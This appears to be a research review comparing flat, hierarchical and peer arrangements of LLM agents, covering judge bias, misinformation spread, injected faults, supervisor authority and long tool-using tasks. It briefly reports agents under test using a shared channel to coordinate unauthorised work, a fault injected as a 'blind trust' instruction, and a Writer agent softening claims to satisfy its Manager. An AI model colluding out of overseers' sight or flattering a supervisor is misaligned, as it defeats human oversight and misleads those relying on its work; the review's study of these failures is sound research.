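Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers were correct without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (41% against 51%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that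 showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

A supervisor that runs on the same model as its workers can still be useful, because finding a flaw doesn't always require solving the problem. In Tanveer's experiment, the worker's own model rejected more wrong answers than either of the other reviewers, although it also rejected many right ones. The supervisor may also have evidence the worker lacked, such as a test result or the original document, which gives it a reason to reject a wrong answer it would otherwise have given itself.

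A second approval adds little protection if both supervisors have the same blind spots. Two independent reviewers who each approve 20% of bad work will both approve only 4% of it, but two identical reviewers will still approve 20%. Li and Hai tested how many approvals a panel should require. They reduced expected losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority by choosing the number according to how harmful it is to accept bad work relative to rejecting good work, and then allowing for correlated errors. Most of the reduction came from weighing the two harms, and a little under a fifth came from allowing for the correlations.

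### Bias when models score one another

Agents could grade each other instead of relying on one judge. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 35 questions each, answer all 420 and score every answer from 1 to 10. The models scored the answers under three conditions, which differed in whether they saw the names of the models that wrote the answers and whether the answers appeared in random order.

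Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did, even with the names hidden, though a few did the opposite. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The first answer scored 0.39 points higher in a fixed order than in a random one. But the same model always came first in the fixed order, so the experiment can't separate an effect of position from something particular to that model's answers.

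Peer scores were still informative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores their peers gave them and 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. Models' bias toward their own answers may explain only part of the gap. Each peer score averages 11 judges, who are nearly the same for every model, whereas a self-score depends on how strict one model is. A lenient model will give itself a high score even if it is equally lenient with every other model.

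Builders can easily reduce these biases by hiding names, shuffling answers and excluding each agent's score for its own work. But these measures don't help when the judges share a misconception. Margalit and colleagues warn that judges may agree because they have similar training data or preferences.

### When some agents read something false

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, traced how a mistake spreads when it starts in one agent's source material. Teams of three agents answered questions about facts, morality and common sense, using Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or gpt-oss-120b. Some agents also read a short false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. No agent tried to deceive the others, and the misinformed agents were not warned that the passage might be false.

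A relevant false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually reduced it by no more than 6. For the debates, the researchers kept only the passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading, so the results apply to particularly effective misinformation.

They compared each debate with a majority vote among three separate answers, with as many from misinformed agents as in the debate. Without this control, a team with one misinformed member might look robust simply because the other two outvote it.

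| Misinformed agents | Debate compared with a vote with the same number misinformed |
|---|---|
| None of 3 | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| 1 of 3 | Never clearly better; 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions when the debate ended in a vote |
| 2 or 3 of 3 | Up to 24 points better when the debate ended in a vote, and up to 29 when it ended in consensus; Llama gained on fewer tasks than the other models |

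When one agent is misinformed, a vote discards its answer, but a debate gives it a chance to persuade the others. When most agents are misinformed, a vote tends to return the false answer, while a debate gives any agent that still has the right answer a chance to change the result. An agent can still have the right answer even when all three have read the passage, since in debates with one misinformed agent, that agent gave the intended wrong answer in only 30–64% of first turns.

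Discussion didn't undo most of the damage, though. Debates among three misinformed agents were 14 to 47 points less accurate than debates among three uninformed ones. For every model and task, they were also at least 16 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read the passage.

The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often than uninformed agents did, so it had more chances to change their answers. But in a given disagreement, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed peer's. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

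The consensus rule in this experiment took the last speaker's answer as final, so a misinformed agent in that position could decide the result. On moral questions with one misinformed agent, voting was more accurate than consensus for all three models. With three misinformed agents, consensus did about as well as voting or better. A builder rarely knows how many agents have read something false, but can avoid letting the last speaker decide.

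Becker and colleagues also tested two remedies. A single sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting when all three agents were misinformed, and it did not measurably lower accuracy when the information was true. An additional agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed 2–25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy for two of the models. This agent contributed only after the others had stated their solutions, so an earlier check might work better.

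### Faulty agents in chains, flat teams and hierarchies

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. They tested six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

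| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Who gives the final output | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Coder | Tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | Assistant or programmer | User agent or main assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.5% |

The hierarchical teams lost the least, but authority may not be the reason. In one of them, Liang and colleagues' debate system MAD, the judge can't order anyone to revise. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer and can compare the faulty one with the others. In a chain, only the coder writes the code, and every later agent inherits its mistakes.

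The mix of tasks may also exaggerate the difference, because one chain system and one flat system did only programming, the task that errors damaged most, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Most importantly, the faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was always a debater or solver, never the judge or critic. The experiment therefore shows that these teams can tolerate a faulty worker, but it didn't test whether they can tolerate a faulty supervisor.

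Adding review helped the more vulnerable teams. Huang, Zhou and colleagues encouraged every agent to challenge the messages it received and added an inspector to correct them. In the best case, these changes recovered 96.4% of the lost performance.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault, such as invented facts, missing requirements, conflicting roles and endless message loops. Systems that looped work back neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made chains collapse. Stronger models weren't always more robust. One fault, "blind trust", adds an instruction to accept everything a particular agent says as true. Under this fault, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). An agent that is better at following instructions is also more likely to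 follow a bad one, which would be a serious weakness in a worker whose supervisor is wrong.

### Depending on a central agent

The hierarchy's advantage disappeared when Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. The study covered more than 29,000 runs, including some without faults. When messages failed, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

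Nearly all of this difference came from the step where an agent hands its evidence to whoever checks it or makes the decision. The flat teams' success rate was about 66 points higher than the others' when that message went missing, but the rates differed by less than one point when faults affected earlier messages. The flat teams did better mainly because the evidence could still reach the deciding agent by another route.

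The two experiments are consistent if the structure matters less than whether the deciding agent has a second source. The judge in MAD could compare a faulty debater with a sound one, whereas the hierarchical teams of Zhou and colleagues had no replacement for the lost evidence. A hierarchy could presumably get the same protection if its supervisor could read the original files and test results as well as the workers' reports. Zhou and colleagues found that recovery measures worked only while at least one undamaged route to the evidence remained.

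Giving the supervisor a second source doesn't help if the supervisor itself fails. Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 94% of the time. If one agent breaks and always gives the wrong answer, the majority is still right 82% of the time. But if a supervisor writes the team's final answer and breaks in the same way, the team is always wrong.

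Damaged messages are also hard to notice. About a fifth of the failures in Zhou and colleagues' experiment gave no immediate sign of a problem, rising to 76.2% when only part of a message arrived. A supervisor may see a readable report and not realise that half the evidence is missing. Requiring certain fields, such as a source and a test result for every claim, would let ordinary software detect some of these gaps.

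Extra communication routes also bring risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested had used a shared channel to coordinate unauthorised work.

### How often the checking itself fails

Experiments with planted faults show what a team can survive, but not which faults arise in ordinary use. Cemri and colleagues studied the latter in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), sorting the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. Meiklejohn lists the frequencies. Three of the types concern checking:

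| Failure | Share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|
| The team stopped too early | 6.2 |
| It didn't check the work, or checked only part of it | 8.2 |
| It checked the work incorrectly | 9.1 |

Together these make up 23.5% of the recorded failures. The figures for all 14 types add up to 100%, so they show each type's share of failures, not how often a given check fails. For example, a framework without a checking agent has fewer chances to check something incorrectly.

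Incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones, so adding a reviewer would address only part of the problem. Still, Meiklejohn reports fewer failures in the systems with explicit checking agents, MetaGPT and ChatDev, and a 15.6% improvement from adding a check against the task's overall objective.

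## Does the authority to send work back improve it?

Many agent frameworks give a manager the power to reject a worker's output and order a revision. It is hard to tell whether this power helps, because hierarchical teams usually also differ from flat ones in their prompts, roles and message routes. The loop-back experiment by Agachan and colleagues comes closest to varying only this power. Model judges rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher, and the flat teams used far fewer tokens.

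### Two teams with the same workers

Both teams wrote business reports about gaming laptops sold on Amazon. A Researcher collected specifications and customer reviews, an Analyst looked for patterns and causes, a Writer wrote the report, and a Critic reviewed it and checked its claims against the source material.

Only the hierarchical team's Manager could send work back, up to twice per run. It also read the whole shared record after every step, while the flat team's Manager saw only the latest output and could only comment on it.

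The researchers filled the roles at random from five models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 122B, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3. For each of 43 laptops, both teams had the same models in the same roles, and each team wrote one report, for a total of 86. The workers also had the same prompts, tools and data. A difference between the two reports on a laptop therefore can't come from a stronger Writer or a product with more reviews.

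However, the experiment compares ordered revision with no revision. A flat run ended as soon as the Critic had reviewed the report, so the Writer had no chance to act on the criticism, and all 43 flat teams delivered their first draft. The experiment therefore can't show what the Writer would have done with the same criticism if revising had been optional.

### Slightly lower scores at a higher cost

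The same five models scored every report from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Usefulness is the average score for how easy the recommendations are to act on, how well the report traces flaws to their causes, and strategic depth. Clarity is the average score for structure, coherence and conciseness.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.36 |
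| Length (words) | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time (seconds) | 210 | 282 |

The flat team's lead was statistically significant for both usefulness (*d* = 0.42, *p* = 0.009) and clarity (*d* = 0.34, *p* = 0.030). *d* is the average difference between the two reports on a product, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 means that the flat team's report is more useful for about two products in three. Both leads are less than a tenth of a point, so the flat team's reports were better fairly often, but only slightly.

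The lead in usefulness came about equally from tracing flaws to their causes and from strategic depth, which measures how well a report connects a laptop's flaws to matters such as return rates and competitors. Of the two, only the difference in strategic depth was statistically significant. The lead in clarity came mainly from conciseness. Hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", although their reports weren't any longer.

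Neither team was better at stating facts from the product listing. Across both teams, 85 of the 86 reports gave every specification correctly, so the Manager had almost nothing to correct. The break-even formula for supervisors implies that reviewing work that is already right can only make it worse.

### What changed between drafts

The hierarchical Writer's first drafts closely resembled the flat reports in length, vocabulary and hedging. They had 3.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 3.3 in the flat reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in hedging appeared during revision. In the 31 runs where the Writer revised its report, the rate rose from 3.5 in the first draft to 5.4 in the second.

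The Writer changed little else. The second draft was 38 words longer on average, and the typical revision kept 88% of the previous text. None of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite, and one was identical to the draft before it. As a hypothetical example, the Writer might change "Customers return this laptop because it overheats" to "Some customers may return this laptop, possibly because it overheats."

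Agachan and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy: the Writer softened its claims to satisfy the Manager instead of reconsidering them. But the Writer may have had a good reason to soften some claims. The Critic used a tool that labelled claims as verified, partly verified or unverified, and a careful author would qualify an unverified claim. Counting hedging words doesn't distinguish sycophancy from justified caution, and nobody measured whether the reports' claims about causes and strategy were true.

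The 53% increase in hedging also amounts to only about two more hedging words in an average report, six instead of four, which seems unlikely to explain the lower scores for strategic depth by itself. The first drafts matched the flat reports on hedging, vocabulary and length, but they may not have matched on quality, because the judges scored only the final reports. Asking the same judges to score the first drafts would test more directly whether revision made the reports worse.

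The scores do fall with more intervention, at least for clarity:

| Times the Manager sent work back | Runs | Clarity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 17 | 4.36 | 4.56 |
| 3 (the limit blocked the third) | 3 | 3.79 | 4.65 |

After adjusting for the Writer's model and the available reviews, each return was associated with a 0.14-point lower clarity score. The returns may not have caused this difference, because the Manager chose which work to send back and probably chose weaker drafts more often. When the Manager sent nothing back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones on the same products, but there were only 11 pairs, so this could be chance.

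The number of returns is also a poor measure of how much the Writer revised, because it includes requests for the Critic to review again. In 15 of the 17 runs with two returns, the Writer revised its report only once.

The clarity result depends heavily on the three runs at the bottom of the table. Without them, the drop per return halves to 0.07 points. They also account for roughly half of the overall clarity gap, if the flat reports on those three laptops were about as clear as the average flat report. In one of the three runs, the software had attached 576 words of the Analyst's notes to the end of the Writer's report, which could well have lowered its score regardless of the revision. The usefulness result doesn't depend on these runs in the same way, because their usefulness scores were close to average.

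### How reliable are the scores?

The judges often disagreed about how good a report was. Their agreement was only 0.08–0.17 for clarity and 0.22–0.30 for usefulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4 gave much lower scores than the other judges. Its low scoring matters less in this experiment than in most, because a judge that gives both reports low scores can still identify the better one.

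The evidence that flat teams scored higher is considerably stronger for usefulness than for clarity. All five judges gave the flat teams higher average scores for usefulness, and that result remained significant after removing any one judge. Four of the five favoured the flat teams on clarity, but that result was no longer significant after removing any one of three particular judges.

Still, the five judge models could share a preference that human readers don't have. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written which. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons. One preferred it for 14 of 20 laptops and the other for 7 of 19. These results neither confirm nor rule out that readers share the judges' preference.

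The experiment also covers only one kind of report about one kind of product, with one Manager prompt. A longer or harder task might leave more errors for a Manager to find.

### Does it help if the supervisor can verify the work?

Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the Manager can verify the work and harms it when the Manager can only give an opinion. They infer this from the contrast between their results and those of other studies; their own experiment didn't vary verification. Both teams had the same checking tool, and the reports already stated the specifications almost perfectly, so the experiment includes no case in which authority combined with verification improved a report.

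It is reasonable to infer that the authority to send work back improves it. Models repaired chemistry claims much more reliably when a database supplied the right value, and an evidence requirement stopped supervisors from replacing correct policy proposals. But neither result shows how much the authority to order a revision adds once a verifier has found the error, because a worker might fix a proven mistake without being ordered to.

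The kind of verifier may matter too. The Critic's tool measured how similar a claim was to the source text, so a false claim that resembled a customer review could pass, while a sound conclusion drawn from several reviews could fail. The researchers suggest that a specific problem, such as a missing section or a failed check, rather than the Manager's general impression of quality, should trigger revision.

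### Patches or rewrites

Sending work back may fail to improve it because the worker only patches its draft. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared reviewers that asked for different kinds of revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote designs for eight systems, such as a URL shortener and a collaborative editor, and three other models scored the designs from 1 to 5. The table shows the weighted average score for five of the 12 arrangements.

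| Arrangement | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One draft without review | 4.51 | $0.08 |
| Review by the same model | 4.49 | $0.42 |
| Reviewer accepts or rejects the design | 4.43 | $0.20 |
| Review by a different model | 4.61 | $0.27 |
| Reviewer orders rewrites of rejected sections | 4.64 | $0.43 |

The design scored lower when a reviewer could accept or reject it than when there was no review. After rejections, the writer added paragraphs on subjects such as security but didn't change the underlying design. The laptop Writer similarly kept its text and added qualifications.

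The highest-scoring version included the instruction "Do NOT patch your previous design" and required the writer to redo rejected sections from scratch. Both reviewers could reject work, so the power to reject can't explain the difference between them.

The rewriting version also allowed up to five rounds and used a more demanding reviewer, so the instruction to rewrite may not account for all of the improvement. In three quarters of its runs, the reviewer never approved the design, so requiring approval before delivery would usually have left nothing to deliver.

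The study was meant to separate the effects of authority, specialised roles and adversarial review. But its arrangements also differed in the models they used, the number of rounds and the way they combined designs. It reports no separate estimate for authority. When three arrangements that merged several designs are excluded, the choice of arrangement explains only 14.5% of the variation in scores.

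The paper claims that all three judges ranked the rewriting version first, but its own scores show that only Claude Opus 4.6 did, while gpt-oss-120b ranked it fourth. It also reports 520 runs, although 12 arrangements, eight tasks and five repetitions make 480. No person scored the designs and nobody built them, so a high score may reflect a more thorough document rather than a system that would work better.

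### A leader instead of a vote

Some experiments on hierarchy give the supervisor a power other than sending work back. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared flat teams that debated and voted with hierarchical teams whose leader made the final decision. The leader gave each subordinate instructions, read the answers and could overrule everyone. The subordinates did not see one another's answers.

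The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on four tests: two of common sense, one of social reasoning and one of recognising implicit hate speech. Flat teams were more accurate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, all except Mistral-7B on hate speech.

The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an average lead of 5.3 points, but its listed accuracies imply 8.2. For social reasoning, the accuracies imply a lead of 9.5 points, but the lead given with the statistical test is 0.9. The difference was statistically significant only on the two common-sense tasks.

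Much of the hierarchical teams' disadvantage may have come from adding a layer of managers. One hierarchical design had a leader and three subordinates, and the other had a leader, two managers and four subordinates. The larger design scored 8 to 22 points lower, depending on the task. If the overall hierarchical scores average the two designs equally, the smaller design was about as accurate as a flat team.

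This experiment therefore provides little evidence about the authority to send work back. A leader could give new instructions between rounds, but its distinctive power was to replace the team's answer with its own. A small model acting as leader can overrule a correct majority. The flat teams could also read one another's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a leader instead of a vote either.

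### A company of agents

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results in favour of hierarchy. Its agents are arranged like the departments of a company. The top layer chooses the workers and sets their budget. The middle layer writes an answer, reviews it and revises it if the reviewer asks. The final layer puts the answer into the form the test requires. In the flat version, agents with the same main roles discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds.

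The table shows the flat team's score first, then the layered team's. MuSiQue questions require facts from several passages. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and MuSR tests reasoning about long stories. Kaesberg and colleagues also used both of these tests.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |
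| MuSR | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The layered teams used 46–79% fewer tokens than the flat ones, so a hierarchy doesn't have to use more. Agachan and colleagues compared a hierarchical team with a flat team in which each worker contributed once. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with seven agents in open discussion, which uses many tokens because every agent reads and writes so much.

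On SQuAD 2.0, part of the layered teams' gain came from declining to answer. They declined on 19–37% of the unanswerable questions, compared with at most 3% for the flat teams. If about half of the questions had no answer, this would account for around 18 of the 32 points gpt-oss-120b gained and around 10 of the 35 points GPT-5 mini gained.

Some of the low scores may also come from how the agents worded their answers rather than what they understood. The scores for SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue measure how many words an answer shares with the reference, so a correct answer in a long sentence loses points. On SQuAD 2.0, a single GPT-5 mini agent scored only 31.3, while a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8 in experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues.

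Results under different budget settings suggest that extra review wasn't the main source of the layered team's gain. On SQuAD 2.0, the strictest setting used less than half as many tokens as the automatic setting in the table, yet Wang and colleagues found only small differences in score between settings. The layered design also changes who plans, what each agent reads and who writes the final answer, so its results can't be credited to the reviewer's authority alone.

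### How much does the task explain?

Agachan and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the type of task. In their account, hierarchy helps with short answers that a supervisor can check, and flat teams do better on open-ended or social questions. But Muralidharan and colleagues' questions also had short answers, with fixed options and an answer key, and the flat teams still did better.

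The explanation works better if it depends on what the supervisor can check during the task, since the supervisor never sees the answer key researchers use to score the team. In MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, a reviewer can compare an answer with the passages. A leader answering a common-sense question usually has only its own judgment, as does a Manager assessing the strategic depth of a laptop report. MuSR falls between these cases because the story contains the clues but doesn't state the answer. The layered team did better on it with only one of the three models.

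The software designs fit this explanation less well. The reviewer that demanded rewrites had no test to run on them, yet the designs it reviewed received the highest average score. Perhaps an order to rewrite can also help by making the writer reconsider a weak section instead of defending it. It's equally possible that the judges preferred the fuller documents this reviewer demanded.

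## Which arrangement suits long tasks with tools?

An agent that answers an exam question usually has everything it needs in the prompt, but one that researches a company or repairs a program has to find things out as it goes, by searching, opening files and running commands. Each result affects what it does next.

An early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose each step of a task goes right 98% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes. The agent then gets through 20 steps without an error 67% of the time, and through 50 steps only 36% of the time. A reviewer who caught and fixed half of the mistakes as they happened, without spoiling any correct steps, would raise these figures to 82% and 61%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why review could be more useful during a long task than after a single answer.

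When agents divide a long task, though, none of them sees all the evidence. A worker that has read ten documents sends only a summary, and its readers can't tell what was left out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so 17–36% of the time, worse than guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A small Llama model failed a similar test described earlier in this report, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

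An agent that depends on reports also has to notice when one is false. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

### One agent, a supervisor or peers

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison on tasks of this kind, testing their five arrangements on six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only eight models on two of the benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Each team had three working agents, and the supervised and hybrid teams also had an orchestrator. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts.

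The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed, with the change relative to one agent in brackets. The peers' result on Terminal-Bench is calculated from the scores of individual models.

| Benchmark | One agent | Supervised team | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 (+80.8%) | 60.9 (+74.5%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 (−1.2%) | 66.4 (+5.6%) |
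| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 (+0.2%) | 34.7 (+9.2%) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 (−50.3%) | 33.2 (−41.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | 50.6 (−3.1%) | 49.4 (−5.4%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 27.8 (−19.2%) | 32.2 (−6.5%) |

The relative gains can make small differences look large. The supervised team's 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise of 28 percentage points, but the peers' 9.2% gain on web research is a rise of less than 3 points.

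The choice between a supervisor and peers mattered much less than the choice between one agent and several. Peers scored higher on four benchmarks and supervised teams on two, and the gap was never more than about five points. On the last two benchmarks, the gap could easily be due to chance, because each model attempted only 20 tasks.

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts don't depend on one another. In one example, one worker read news and regulatory material, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to run these searches one after another and covered less ground. But even independent agents scored 57% higher than a single agent, so most of the gain seems to come from using several agents, with supervision or discussion adding the rest.

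On PlanCraft, by contrast, every kind of team did worse than one agent, with losses ranging from 39% for the hybrid team to 70% for independent agents. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The supervised team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

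Kim and colleagues blame the budget for these losses, saying that tokens spent on messages were not available for planning. They tried to give every arrangement the same budget, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. The settings allow a single agent 10 steps per task, three peers up to 27 in total, and three supervised workers up to 45. A single agent also had about three times as much success per token as a supervised team, though their overall success rates were nearly the same, which shouldn't happen if both used the same number of tokens.

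If the teams did use more computation, that may explain some of their gain on financial analysis. Their losses on PlanCraft would then be more likely to come from dividing the task unnecessarily than from a shortage of tokens.

### What the error figures measure

The study is often quoted for its two figures on error amplification. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues wrote on Google's research blog that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with an orchestrator limited this to 4.4. They described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

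The revised paper makes clear that both numbers, including the 17.2 for unsupervised teams, are trace-level factors. They are estimates, based on the tokens in records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper measures the ratio of failed tasks separately and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. That ratio couldn't be 17.2 if a single agent failed on 40% of tasks, because the team's failure rate would then be 688%.

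The table shows the trace-level factors next to the average success rates. The last column is calculated from those success rates, and for most teams it is slightly below the paper's range.

| Arrangement | Trace-level error factor | Tasks completed (%) | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6 | 1.00 |
| Supervised team | 4.4 | 46.3 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid team | 5.1 | 45.2 | 1.03 |
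| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7 | 0.98 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0 | 1.18 |

The figure for peers is 7.8, compared with 4.4 under a supervisor. By this measure, errors caused less than twice as much extra work among peers, and the peers still completed slightly more tasks. The 17.2 figure is for independent agents, which don't review one another, so it doesn't help in choosing between a supervisor and peers.

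The factors also may not apply equally to all six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues use the same value for an arrangement on every benchmark, and they had already reported 17.2 and 4.4 in January, before they added the last two benchmarks. The error factor did not predict success by itself once they adjusted for other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.658).

Their breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret. The table shows error rates in percent.

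| Type of error | One agent | Supervised team | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Accumulating numerical errors | 20.9–24.1 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Forgetting something already established | 15.8–25.2 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Misreading messages or conflicting over tasks | – | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Supervised teams forgot established facts less often than peer teams, perhaps because the orchestrator sees every worker's findings. Both kinds of team did better than a single agent on all three errors that a single agent can make. The hybrid team had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, probably because its agents received messages from both the orchestrator and other workers and so had more chances to misunderstand one another.

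### Predicting which arrangement will work

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts a system's success rate from its language model's capability, the numbers of tools and agents, a single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as message frequency. They cross-validated it by fitting it to some of the combinations and predicting the others. Its *R*² was 0.373, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. *R*² rose to 0.413 when they used a measure of capability based on the six benchmarks themselves.

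Most of that predictive power has little to do with how the agents coordinate. A simpler version using only capability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360.

The January account was more optimistic. It covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks, gave an *R*² of 0.513, and reported that the model identified the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". The revised paper keeps the 87% but describes it as a result for held-out combinations within the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the model predicted its success rates poorly. A builder with a new kind of task would be in the same situation.

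The model also wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best on web research with three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. In each case, either a supervised team or peers did better.

| Model | One agent (%) | Supervised team (%) | Peers (%) | Hybrid team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

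Even so, the supervised teams and the peers beat the single agent with all three models, so the results from the older models don't justify concluding that teams won't help better ones.

**The 45% rule.** Kim and colleagues advise against adding agents when a single agent already completes more than about 45% of tasks. They derive this threshold from the estimated effect of adding agents:

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)

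The effect reaches zero when the score is 0.17 standard deviations above average, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%. But the first number is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, this threshold could lie between 0.3 standard deviations below average and 0.7 above.

The term for diminishing returns is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) when the researchers account for similarities within each benchmark, although they call diminishing returns their most robust finding. The result that holds up in this check is only that systems do better where a single agent does well.

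They also report that the rule matched 94% of the results on the two newest benchmarks. Their scores show 15 matches out of 16 if a model counts as benefiting when the best of its four teams beats the single agent. With only 20 tasks per score, the best of four teams will often beat a low-scoring single agent by luck. The single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 16 cases. A supervised team chosen in advance would have beaten it in only five of those nine, and a team of peers would also have beaten it in five.

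A low single-agent score is therefore a reason to try a team, but it is weak evidence that a particular team will help. A better guide seems to be whether the work divides into parts that agents can do separately, since results differed so much between PlanCraft and financial analysis.

### What builders report

Companies that build agent systems have tested larger teams on longer projects, but usually without a controlled comparison, and they have an interest in presenting their products well. After Anthropic and OpenAI released tools for managing teams of agents, Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing* (February 2026) reported that no independent evaluation had confirmed the benefit of such tools.

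Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, sends subagents to investigate different parts of it, and decides whether their findings are enough. On the company's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

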